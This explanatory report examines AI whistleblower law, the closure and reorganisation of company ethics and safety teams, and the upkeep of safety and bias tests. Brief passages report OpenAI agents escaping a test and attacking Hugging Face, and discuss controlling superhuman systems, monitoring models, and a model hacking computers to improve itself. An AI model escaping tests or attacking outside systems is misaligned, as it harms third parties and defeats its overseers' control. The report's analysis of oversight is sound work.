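| European Union directive | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | An internal channel or public authority, and the public in limited cases |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI objects that employees can rarely calculate the potential casualties or damage from a new kind of risk. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before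 it passed, according to a California State Assembly analysis, although companies often hire contractors to attack and test models.

The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have done this as of January 2026. An employee of another company may therefore need an unpublished figure for training compute to work out whether the law applies.

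According to the text of the law on FindLaw, a covered employee who sues over her dismissal has to show only that her protected report probably contributed to it. The company must then produce "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a large developer, but the employee can also seek damages and legal costs.

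SB 53 would probably not have protected the three OpenAI researchers for anything they told METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. The law could help them if they had warned a manager about a catastrophic risk and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. SB 53 does not protect public statements either. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who went public in September with fears that AI would escape human control, after which lawmakers called for new rules.

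Most bias findings fall outside SB 53. The researcher with the name test might have protection under California's general law if she believed that an employer was using the chatbot to screen applicants illegally and reported it to the state. She would be less likely to have protection for reporting that the chatbot usually describes nurses as women, which is unlikely to break any law. She could not use these laws in either case to make her employer approve the paper.

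San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* quotes a critic of SB 53 who said legislators had "winnowed" the protections down to certain staff and certain threats. Other safety organisations, some with funding from AI companies, urged states to be cautious, arguing that too much compulsory transparency could put leading developers at a disadvantage. That is a better argument against publishing technical details than against letting employees report danger to the authorities.

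The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI workers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill that would protect workers who report substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, without the 50-person threshold. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, this time including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Bias could qualify if it endangered health, for example if a model missed symptoms in darker-skinned patients.

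### Internal channels and company policies

SB 53 also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously within the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports with its directors and officers every quarter. LawAI notes that an employee can use the channel in good faith and still lack protection from retaliation, because the law also requires that she had reasonable cause for her belief. If her identity became known and her evidence was weak, she might have no claim.

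Internal complaint channels suit dangers that the company can fix quickly. They are less useful for disputes over publication, because the managers who stopped a paper may also judge the complaint.

Companies can promise more than the law requires. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But outsiders often can't read companies' rules. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. A whistleblowing policy also doesn't cover when researchers may publish. For that, a company would need to state who reviews papers, how long they may take, on what grounds they may refuse, and who hears appeals.

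### How to find out what goes unpublished

The best evidence would come from companies' own review records. Suppose a company's researchers submit 400 papers in a year, and 40 of them contain results unfavourable to its products. The company stops eight of those 40 and two of the other 360. It has stopped 2.5% of all papers, but 20% of those with unfavourable results and 0.6% of the rest. If it published only the total, it would look very open. Someone outside the company would have to read the drafts and decide which results were unfavourable.

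Review records don't include work that researchers drop because they expect a refusal. A public register of planned tests, like the registers for drug trials, would reveal some of this work, because outsiders could count how many of the tests had published results. The company could keep dangerous details out of the public entries. Evaluators working inside the company could check the register against internal files, although companies sometimes redact what evaluators publish.

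Surveys of former staff would be easier to arrange. A useful survey would ask everyone who left a research team in a given period whether company review had stopped, delayed or changed a paper, and why. People with a grievance are more likely to answer, so the survey would need a high response rate.

Lawsuits can reveal documents that companies would not volunteer, as they did with the tobacco industry. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings that accused Meta of shelving a study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. Cases like this show that companies sometimes hold back unwelcome results, but not how often, because people sue over only a few products.

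By January 2027, California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised reports of critical safety incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. Developers also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but those stay confidential. A bias paper that a company had blocked would probably not appear in any of these documents.

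## Layoffs and reorganisations of ethics and safety teams

A company can also end a line of research by closing the team that does it. Since 2022, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI have closed or broken up at least seven teams that worked on AI ethics or safety, and OpenAI disputes a report that it did the same to an eighth. Twitter laid off almost all of its team. The other companies moved most of the people elsewhere in the company and often said this would bring their work closer to the products. Such a move can help or hurt the research, depending largely on who controls the researchers' time afterwards and who hears their objections.

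### Four kinds of change

Suppose a chatbot company has a ten-person team that tests for bias. The team has its own computing budget. Its head reports to the chief technology officer and can ask to delay a launch.

A company that dismisses its ethics or safety team saves the salaries and the computing budget but loses the people who know how the tests work. Nobody then has the job of objecting to a biased product, so an engineer who notices a problem has to raise it with her own manager, on top of her other work.

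If a company spreads a ten-person ethics or safety team among its product groups, it still pays the researchers, but each group controls its researcher's time. A researcher who finds a bias reports it to the manager who has to launch the product. That manager can also give her different work, and the company would have no reason to announce the change.

If the company moves the team under another chief, such as the head of research, the ten people stay together, and their budget becomes part of a larger one that the new chief divides up. A request to delay a launch now goes to someone with her own deadlines and has to pass through one more level to reach the top. But if the new chief has more influence than the old one, the team may get more computing power and see new models earlier.

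A company can change a team's task without changing its budget or reporting line. A team that moves from bias to factual errors keeps its authority over factual errors but loses its authority over bias.

### Closures and mergers from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Team | Size | What the company did and why | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Disbanded it, to put resources into teams for specific issues | Meta expected most to do similar work elsewhere in the company but guaranteed no jobs |
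| November 2022 | Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Not published | Dismissed it in general layoffs, citing heavy losses | All but one member lost their jobs |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, seven at the end | Closed it during 10,000 job cuts, saying its overall spending on responsible AI was growing | Most had moved to other teams in October 2022; the last seven lost their jobs |
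| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Not published | Broke it up, to bring staff closer to product development | Mostly to generative AI products, some to AI infrastructure |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 | Broke it up, to integrate its work with other research | Other teams at OpenAI; both leaders left |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Not published | Broke it up when its head left, with no detailed reason | Other teams at OpenAI |
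| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Seven | Broke it up in what it called a routine reorganisation | Other teams; the leader became chief futurist |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Safety Systems | Not published | Put it under a vice president of research and safety, to involve it earlier in decisions | They stayed, but the head left |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Not published | Reportedly disbanded it, which OpenAI denies | Existing teams, divided by subject |

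These cases are too few to show whether companies find bias research easier to cut than safety research. Only Twitter and Microsoft dismissed people outright, and both closed ethics teams, while OpenAI reassigned its safety staff. But both dismissals came during company-wide layoffs, and Meta reassigned most of its ethics staff.

In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that an executive had told Microsoft's ethics team in October 2022 that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups and dismissed the rest five months later. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules. According to former members, the closed team had shown designers how to apply those rules to a particular product. It had also warned that an image generator could take work from living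 artists by copying their styles.

At other companies, researchers have left without any announcement that a team was closing. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had recently left the small safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while its chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people. Amazon and Microsoft cut thousands of jobs in 2025 without saying how many were in responsible AI. The Amazon-owned streaming site Twitch dismissed its responsible AI staff in 2023, according to the Washington Post.

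### Twitter's ethics team and its study of amplification

Twitter's team was unusual because it published unflattering findings about its employer's main product. Rumman Chowdhury, who had studied ethics work inside companies, took charge in early 2021. That year the team's researchers tested the software that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and found that it favoured women over men and, to a lesser extent, white people over Black people. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically, and the team then offered outsiders prizes for finding other biases in the same software.

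Its best-known study concerned politics. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, including Luca Belli of the ethics team, published *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* in October 2021. When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it had randomly chosen a group of users who would keep seeing posts in order of time. This control group included nearly two million accounts that were active each day. The researchers could therefore measure how much further a politician's posts travelled among users with the personalised feed:

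amplification = (reach in the personalised group ÷ reach in the control group) − 1

Reach here is the share of each group that saw the posts. If 10% of the control group and 15% of the personalised group saw them, the amplification is 50%.

The study covered posts by legislators in seven countries during 2020. In all but Germany, the personalised feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in Britain.

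The random assignment in Huszár and colleagues' study is strong evidence that the personalised feed caused the difference in reach between parties, but the study did not establish how. The software may have favoured right-wing posts directly, or it may have favoured posts that drew many replies, which right-wing politicians happened to write more often. The researchers found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians, and no sign that the feed favoured extreme parties over mainstream ones.

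Musk bought Twitter at the end of October 2022. On 4 November he cut about half of the company's staff, including nearly all of the ethics team, and said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. That reason did not concern the team's research, so he could have cut the team without having read its work.

The dismissals at Twitter made its amplification study hard to repeat. The company published part of its recommendation code in March 2023, but readers can't calculate amplification from code without the trained models and records of who saw what. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues ran a partial substitute. They recruited users, recorded what the personalised feed showed them, and compared it with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The personalised feed favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Researchers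 can examine the feed from outside in this way, but their participants are volunteers, and they can't recreate the control group that Twitter had kept for years.

### Superalignment and the promised 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, to research how to control future systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and the company had told the remaining 25 or so staff that it was reassigning them.

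*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who said the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a share of the company's regular budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between reviews, but managers routinely turned them down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of those people told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The wording suggests a total of 20 units over four years. An even split would have given the team five units a year, or about four in the ten months it existed. But OpenAI could also have planned to provide one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Someone who read the promise as 20% every year would have expected about 17 units by the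 time the team closed.

A total far below 20% therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was behind schedule in May 2024. The refused requests are better evidence that it was. If OpenAI had delivered only a small part of the computing power it owed the team, it could have granted some of those requests early. Closing the team also left nobody to claim the rest.

In August 2024 Sam Altman described OpenAI's commitment differently, writing that it would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Those efforts could include ordinary product work.

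In a December 2023 paper, the team studied how people might supervise a model more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. The small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model did better than the small one, though usually worse than it would have done with correct labels. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

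According to five of the sources, the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough standing to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. The team was separate and prominent and had been publicly promised funding, but it still depended on senior managers who could refuse its requests.

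OpenAI told Axios that it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the team's work more deeply with its research groups (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (reported by Goldman and Kahn, 2024, among others). Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and argued for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". According to Kahn, this meant more testing of models already in development and less theoretical work on future ones.

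Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, later that month to lead similar work, so some of the research continued there.

### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

OpenAI changed its safety structure at least twice more in the first seven months of 2026. In February, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, it moved the seven members of Mission Alignment to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July. OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Gizmodo described it as apparently the successor to Superalignment, although Superalignment's job had been to work out how to control such systems.

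The larger change came days later, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would replace him temporarily. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

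Chen said that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. He also said that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate. That is a sensible reason to involve safety staff earlier, but also a reason to worry about who decides when a safety test conflicts with a launch date, because Glaese is now responsible for both. However, she had been head of alignment, so the merger also gave someone from the safety side a senior research post.

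At the end of July, OpenAI reorganised Preparedness, the team that tested whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

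The two accounts largely overlap. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, and the Financial Times did not report that the work had stopped or that anyone had lost their job. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic only in February, moved to a narrower role studying AI that improves itself. The accounts differ on whether people who work on different risks but share a boss are still a team. OpenAI could answer that by saying whether they share a budget and whether anyone still writes a single assessment of each model.

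Assessing a model's risks together matters because they can combine. Suppose one group finds that a model is good at hacking but below the company's danger threshold, and another finds that it is good at running its own research but also below the threshold. Each group might approve the model, but someone who looked at both results might ask whether it could break into other computers and use them to improve itself.

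Under the 2023 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the old team ran tests, an internal advisory group made recommendations, and the company's leaders decided. The Next Web overstates the team's power by suggesting that it "owned that call" when a model became too dangerous. With the change, staff could lose a recognised group whose job was to bring bad news to those leaders.

The change looked badly timed because OpenAI had just revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, the sort of event Preparedness was meant to anticipate. But in early August the company slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a critical threshold. So some part of the process still worked after the change, although the tests may have begun under the old arrangement.

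Brockman said the change would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI may also have made the change because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and because Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company also closed its video app, Sora, so safety was not the only area it reorganised.

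Several leaders left in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also left. One anonymous source told Axios that the company was finally clearing out underperforming leaders, while another, quoted by the Financial Times, described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff. Neither account shows why any particular safety leader left. Gizmodo found no direct evidence that OpenAI had removed Heidecke to release products faster. OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers that autumn in a separate dispute over how they had handled information.

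### Whether safety staff do more good inside product teams

The main argument for moving safety staff into product or research teams is that they can change a design before it is finished. A separate team often sees a model only shortly before launch, when acting on a serious objection would cause a delay. A researcher who works with the engineers every day can suggest different training data months earlier. She also learns what the model is for, which helps her choose realistic tests.

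Separate teams can also become isolated. When OpenAI broke up Superalignment, several safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them dynamic". The Next Web adds that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten. Musk has said that safety is everyone's job at xAI and that a separate department without power mainly reassures outsiders.

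Critics reply that a researcher inside a product team loses the power to object. Her manager sets her pay and wants to launch on time. If she thinks the launch should wait, she has to persuade that manager, and if she fails she may have nobody else to ask. Without a shared team, she is also less likely to learn that colleagues in other product teams have seen the same fault. And when everyone is responsible for safety, it can be hard to tell who should have caught a problem.

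Interviews with people who do this work give some support to both arguments. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), which Chowdhury co-wrote shortly before she joined Twitter. Interviewees said that their companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, and that it was often unclear who was accountable for ethical problems. Many did the work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it under their companies' usual performance measures.

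Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers who promoted ethics inside their companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They found that companies hindered this work by putting product launches first, rewarding what they could measure, and reorganising often. Ethics staff rarely had formal authority, so they relied on engineers who trusted them and would answer their questions. A reorganisation broke up those relationships, and staff had to start again with new people, so it can do damage even when the new structure looks better. The study also found that staff who pressed their concerns took a personal risk, which fell most heavily on people from marginalised backgrounds.

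For *It's about Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who build software, not only ethics specialists, and interviewed 21. Fear of losing a job or a work visa stopped some of them from raising concerns, and those who did speak often lacked the power to change anything. Safety researchers who join a product team would face the same pressures unless someone outside the team protected them.

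These studies can't show which structure works better. Their samples are small, people with complaints may have been more willing to take part, and none of the studies compared similar teams under different structures. They also mostly concern ethics rather than catastrophic risk.

These cases suggest that separation alone gives a team little power. OpenAI's Superalignment team and Microsoft's ethics team were both separate, but Superalignment couldn't get GPUs and Microsoft's team couldn't protect itself when the company's priorities changed. Twitter's team had more success with image cropping because the company was willing to act on its findings, but it lost that support when the company changed hands.

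Companies have an option between keeping a separate safety team and having none. Banks often have risk staff who work beside traders but report to a chief risk officer, who does not share the traders' targets. An AI company could likewise place safety researchers in product teams while someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule sets their pay and hears their objections. OpenAI's new structure partly does this, since the leads for different risks report to the head of safety, but she reports to an executive who also runs research. In 2024, The Information raised a similar doubt about the company's new safety committee, because Altman was one of its four members.

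A company could test its arrangement by recording every serious warning from safety staff, how long managers took to answer, and whether the product changed. If warnings led to changes more often after a merger, the case for integration would be much stronger. A fall in warnings would be harder to interpret, because engineers might be fixing problems early or staff might have stopped reporting them.

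### Why announced closures are a poor measure of effort

Team closures make news partly because they are easy to see. Suppose one company breaks up a ten-person team, and each member then spends half her time on safety in a product group. The company has lost the equivalent of five full-time researchers. If another company keeps its 30-person team open but doesn't replace 14 people who resign, it loses nearly three times as many.

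OpenAI also seems to have lost safety researchers through individual departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that only about 16 were left by August. He described this as people "individually giving up", not a coordinated departure. His figures are rough, he had left in April, and he was a critic of the company. But even a rough count is a better guide to how much research was going on than the date a team was formally dissolved.

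Counting closures can also overstate the loss, because reassigned staff may carry on with the same projects and a company may hire new safety researchers without announcing it. When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in 2023, it said it was increasing its investment in responsible AI, but it published no breakdown that outsiders could check. A company that never had a safety team would also look better on a list of closures than one that had built several and closed some.

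Counting closures also misses teams that stay open but change what they work on. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools to help monitor its models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

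The team still exists, so a count of closures would not include this change. Its new work may reduce risk sooner. If powerful models are arriving quickly, a partial method in 2027 could be worth more than a full explanation in 2035. But Anthropic has also reduced its effort on a long-term problem that few outsiders can study on the most capable models, because most don't have the weights.

Companies could give a more useful picture by reporting the staff hours and computing power they spend on bias and safety research each year. They would need to use the same definitions each year and count product testing separately. With these figures, outsiders could have checked OpenAI's 20% promise, and they could follow what happens to a team's work after a merger.

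## How a safety test is kept running and how it lapses

To find out whether models are becoming safer or less biased, someone has to keep running the same test on comparable terms, across successive models and changes of staff. This is hard because code stops working, companies withdraw tools and models, and the people who understand a test take other jobs. Some tests should be retired, but outsiders often can't tell whether a test was dropped for good reason or neglected.

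### What a test needs

The name test, for example, checks whether a chatbot scores job applicants differently by race and sex. To repeat it every year, a team needs the dataset of CVs and names, working code to submit them, a computing budget of a few hundred dollars, and access to each new model. It also needs earlier scores to compare with and people who know the test's flaws. If nobody remembers that the names used for one racial group also suggested older applicants, the next team may mistake an age bias for a racial one.

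The table gives a typical way for each part to fail in each setting.

| Part | Company | University | Nonprofit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The questions get into the company's own training data | The authors post the questions online, where developers collect them | A partner's permission to use the data expires | Only staff with security clearance can update secret questions |
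| Working code | Engineers replace the system it runs on | The student who wrote it graduates, and a software update breaks it | Donors pay for new tests but not repairs | A contractor wrote it, and the contract ends |
| Computing budget | A product team needs the GPUs | The grant ends | Free credits run out | Ministers cut or redirect the money |
| Model access | The company shuts down the old model it needs for comparison | The developer changes the model without notice | The developer doesn't renew an access agreement | The developer declines to hand over its next model |
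| People who know its flaws | A reorganisation moves them to other work | Students and temporary researchers leave | Companies hire them | Companies hire them at higher pay |
| Earlier scores | A new team can't find the old settings | The paper gives a score but not the exact prompts | A confidentiality agreement keeps them private | They stay secret, even from later partners |

A new team with funding can repair many of these failures, for example by rewriting the code or buying more computing time, but it can't produce a missing score for a model that no longer runs anywhere.

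### Changing the test between two models

Suppose Model A scores 90% on a bias test, where a higher score means less bias. The company then replaces the test, and Model B scores 85% on the new one. Model B may be more biased, or the new test may be harder. Finding out which requires running at least one model on both tests.

If Model A scores 80% on the new test, Model B's 85% is five points better, even though the published figure fell. If Model A scores 92%, Model B is seven points worse. Running Model B on the old test would show whether both tests rank the models in the same order. If they don't, they are probably measuring different kinds of bias, and the company should report both results.

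The difference could also be due to chance. A five-point gap could easily be luck on a test with 200 questions, but probably not on one with 2,000. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) examined 24 benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing models. For 14 of them, the developers had neither run the test repeatedly on the same model nor reported any statistical uncertainty.

A company has to make this comparison while it can still run Model A. Outsiders can use an open-weight model as a permanent reference and run it on every new version of the test.

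### How well researchers maintain their tests

*BetterBench* also graded the benchmarks on maintenance, which covered whether the developers checked that the code still worked, gave users a way to report problems, and named a contact. The team scored 46 good practices out of 15 points each and considered an average of 10 reasonably good. Maintenance averaged 9.6. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for reproducing the original results, and four more had scripts for only some of the results.

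These grades rest on what developers had published, and a listed contact may never answer. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the code itself for 31 safety benchmarks from late 2022 to late 2024, which covered false statements by models and two kinds of attack on models. Two doctoral researchers tried each benchmark separately, with a four-hour limit, and the team kept the better result.

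Only 12 of the 31 (39%) ran without changes, or half of the 24 that had code. Another nine ran after repairs, three didn't run at all, and seven had no code. The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file locations that existed only on the author's computer. Chu and colleagues did not establish how much of this code had once worked and how much had never run on anyone else's machine.

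These repairs can affect the results, so two teams that fix the same benchmark differently may publish scores under one name for what are now two different tests. Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years in whether the code ran, but they could have missed a real change because they had only two benchmarks from the first half-year and three from the last.

### A toxicity test that loses its scoring tool

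Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. It will close on 31 December 2026. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Two well-known benchmarks depend on the API: RealToxicityPrompts, in which a model continues the start of a sentence, and the toxicity part of HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford.

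The scores had stopped being comparable well before Jigsaw announced the closure, because it retrained Perspective without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored the same prompts from RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A developer's model could therefore have seemed to become less toxic just because it was tested later. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test.

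There were good reasons to replace Perspective. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often. Some developers also used it to remove toxic text from their training data. Testing their models with the same tool could then hide its mistakes, because the test would repeat the ones made in filtering.

Jigsaw wrote in Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that "we are setting our sights on new challenges", and did not give these flaws as its reason for closing the tool. It also wrote that it would not directly help users move to another one. Jigsaw seems more likely to have lost interest in the test than to have decided that it had served its purpose.

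Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The designers of a new tool can score the same text and see where their scores differ from Perspective's. But the archive won't have scores for what a new model writes in 2027, so nobody will be able to add that model to the old rankings on the same terms. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models behind the service, which would solve much of this problem.

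A company can also hand a test over, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. The new owner still needs money, and research grants usually end long before a test stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues want several institutions to share the cost, so that no single funder can end a test by leaving, but they don't estimate that cost.

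### When a test should end

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons to retire a test. One is saturation, when models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. Another is contamination, when the questions have leaked into training data and a model may have memorised the answers. A test may also measure a task that no longer matters or contain too many wrong answers. In MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.

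The ambiguous questions in BBQ, the bias test in Anthropic's system card, are clearly saturated. They would still be worth running occasionally, because they take few resources to run and a change in training could bring back an old fault.

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that whoever retires a test publish the reason, suggest a replacement and explain how to interpret old scores. If only part of a test is faulty, they recommend repairing that part and giving the test a new version number. If no one is left to maintain a test, they suggest that a public body such as the European Union's AI Office could include it in a published list of tests to avoid. They also point out that developers have little reason to retire a flawed test that makes their models look good. Continuing to use a test can therefore be harmful if a company keeps reporting results that are no longer informative.

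An outsider can look at the last scores before a test disappeared for clues to why it ended. If all models scored close to 100%, retiring the test was probably sensible. If scores still varied widely and nobody offered a replacement, the test more likely lapsed for lack of staff or interest, though a company may also have wanted to avoid a bad result.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It tested major models in each category and published the results. In one persuasion test, a model tried to persuade another to give it money.

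OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

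The company did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but its wording suggests it was the definition of severe harm. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the only technical explanation was the rule about immediate or irremediable harm. He objected that persuasion could be impossible to stop once it had started.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because of what it thought the framework should cover, not because the tests were saturated or leaked. A company with few people to test for dangers may reasonably concentrate on the worst ones. But when OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks, it made them a "research category" and promised to keep improving its tests for them, which it did not promise for persuasion.

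OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may prevent harm, but they don't show before release whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

OpenAI dropped the requirement to test for persuasion, but it may not have stopped testing. It said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, and it may be doing so privately. Nothing public links the decision to the closure of a team.

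The category OpenAI dropped has since returned under the name "harmful manipulation". Google DeepMind (2025) added it to its own framework that September, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that was online by May 2026, also includes it. If OpenAI now uses different tests, it would have to run them on an older model to learn whether the risk has grown since it dropped the category.

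### Whether closing a team ends its tests

The link between team closures and lapsed tests is mostly inferred. Meta described its bias tests in detail for Llama 2 in July 2023, broke up its Responsible AI team that November, and described such tests only vaguely for a later model. The tests may have lapsed with the team, or Meta may have kept running them without publishing the results. Twitter does not seem to have repeated its study of political amplification after dismissing its ethics team. A link is more plausible here because almost everyone who knew the method had left, though the new owner may not have wanted such a study from any team.

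The case of Perspective is better documented, but it shows the effect of closing a tool. Jigsaw's decision to close it will end other people's tests, and the company did not say that it had closed a team.

To establish that a team's closure ended a test, outsiders would need the company's records of when it last ran the test and who decided to stop. They would also need to know whether another team had taken over the test.

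### Whether written frameworks keep tests running

A safety framework can help a test outlast its team by making the test an obligation of the whole company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

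One criterion was how often a company promises to test its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it set both a time limit and a limit on how much additional computing it could use between tests. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. A company that sets no schedule can let its tests lapse without breaking a promise.

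Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, and companies don't always keep their promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

Companies can also weaken a framework by rewriting it. Google DeepMind's second version named three internal oversight councils, but the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders would find it harder to tell who should have reviewed a missing test after a reorganisation. xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document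 without changing what it does.

Even a strict framework may require testing for a risk without requiring any particular test. OpenAI promises to test for cybersecurity risks but can choose new tests for each model. If it did, cybersecurity testing would continue, but the scores would be no more comparable than those of Models A and B. OpenAI also relies on automated tests for every major release and lets its advisory group decide when experts should investigate further. Automated tests are easier to hand to a new team, but someone still has to notice when they stop working.

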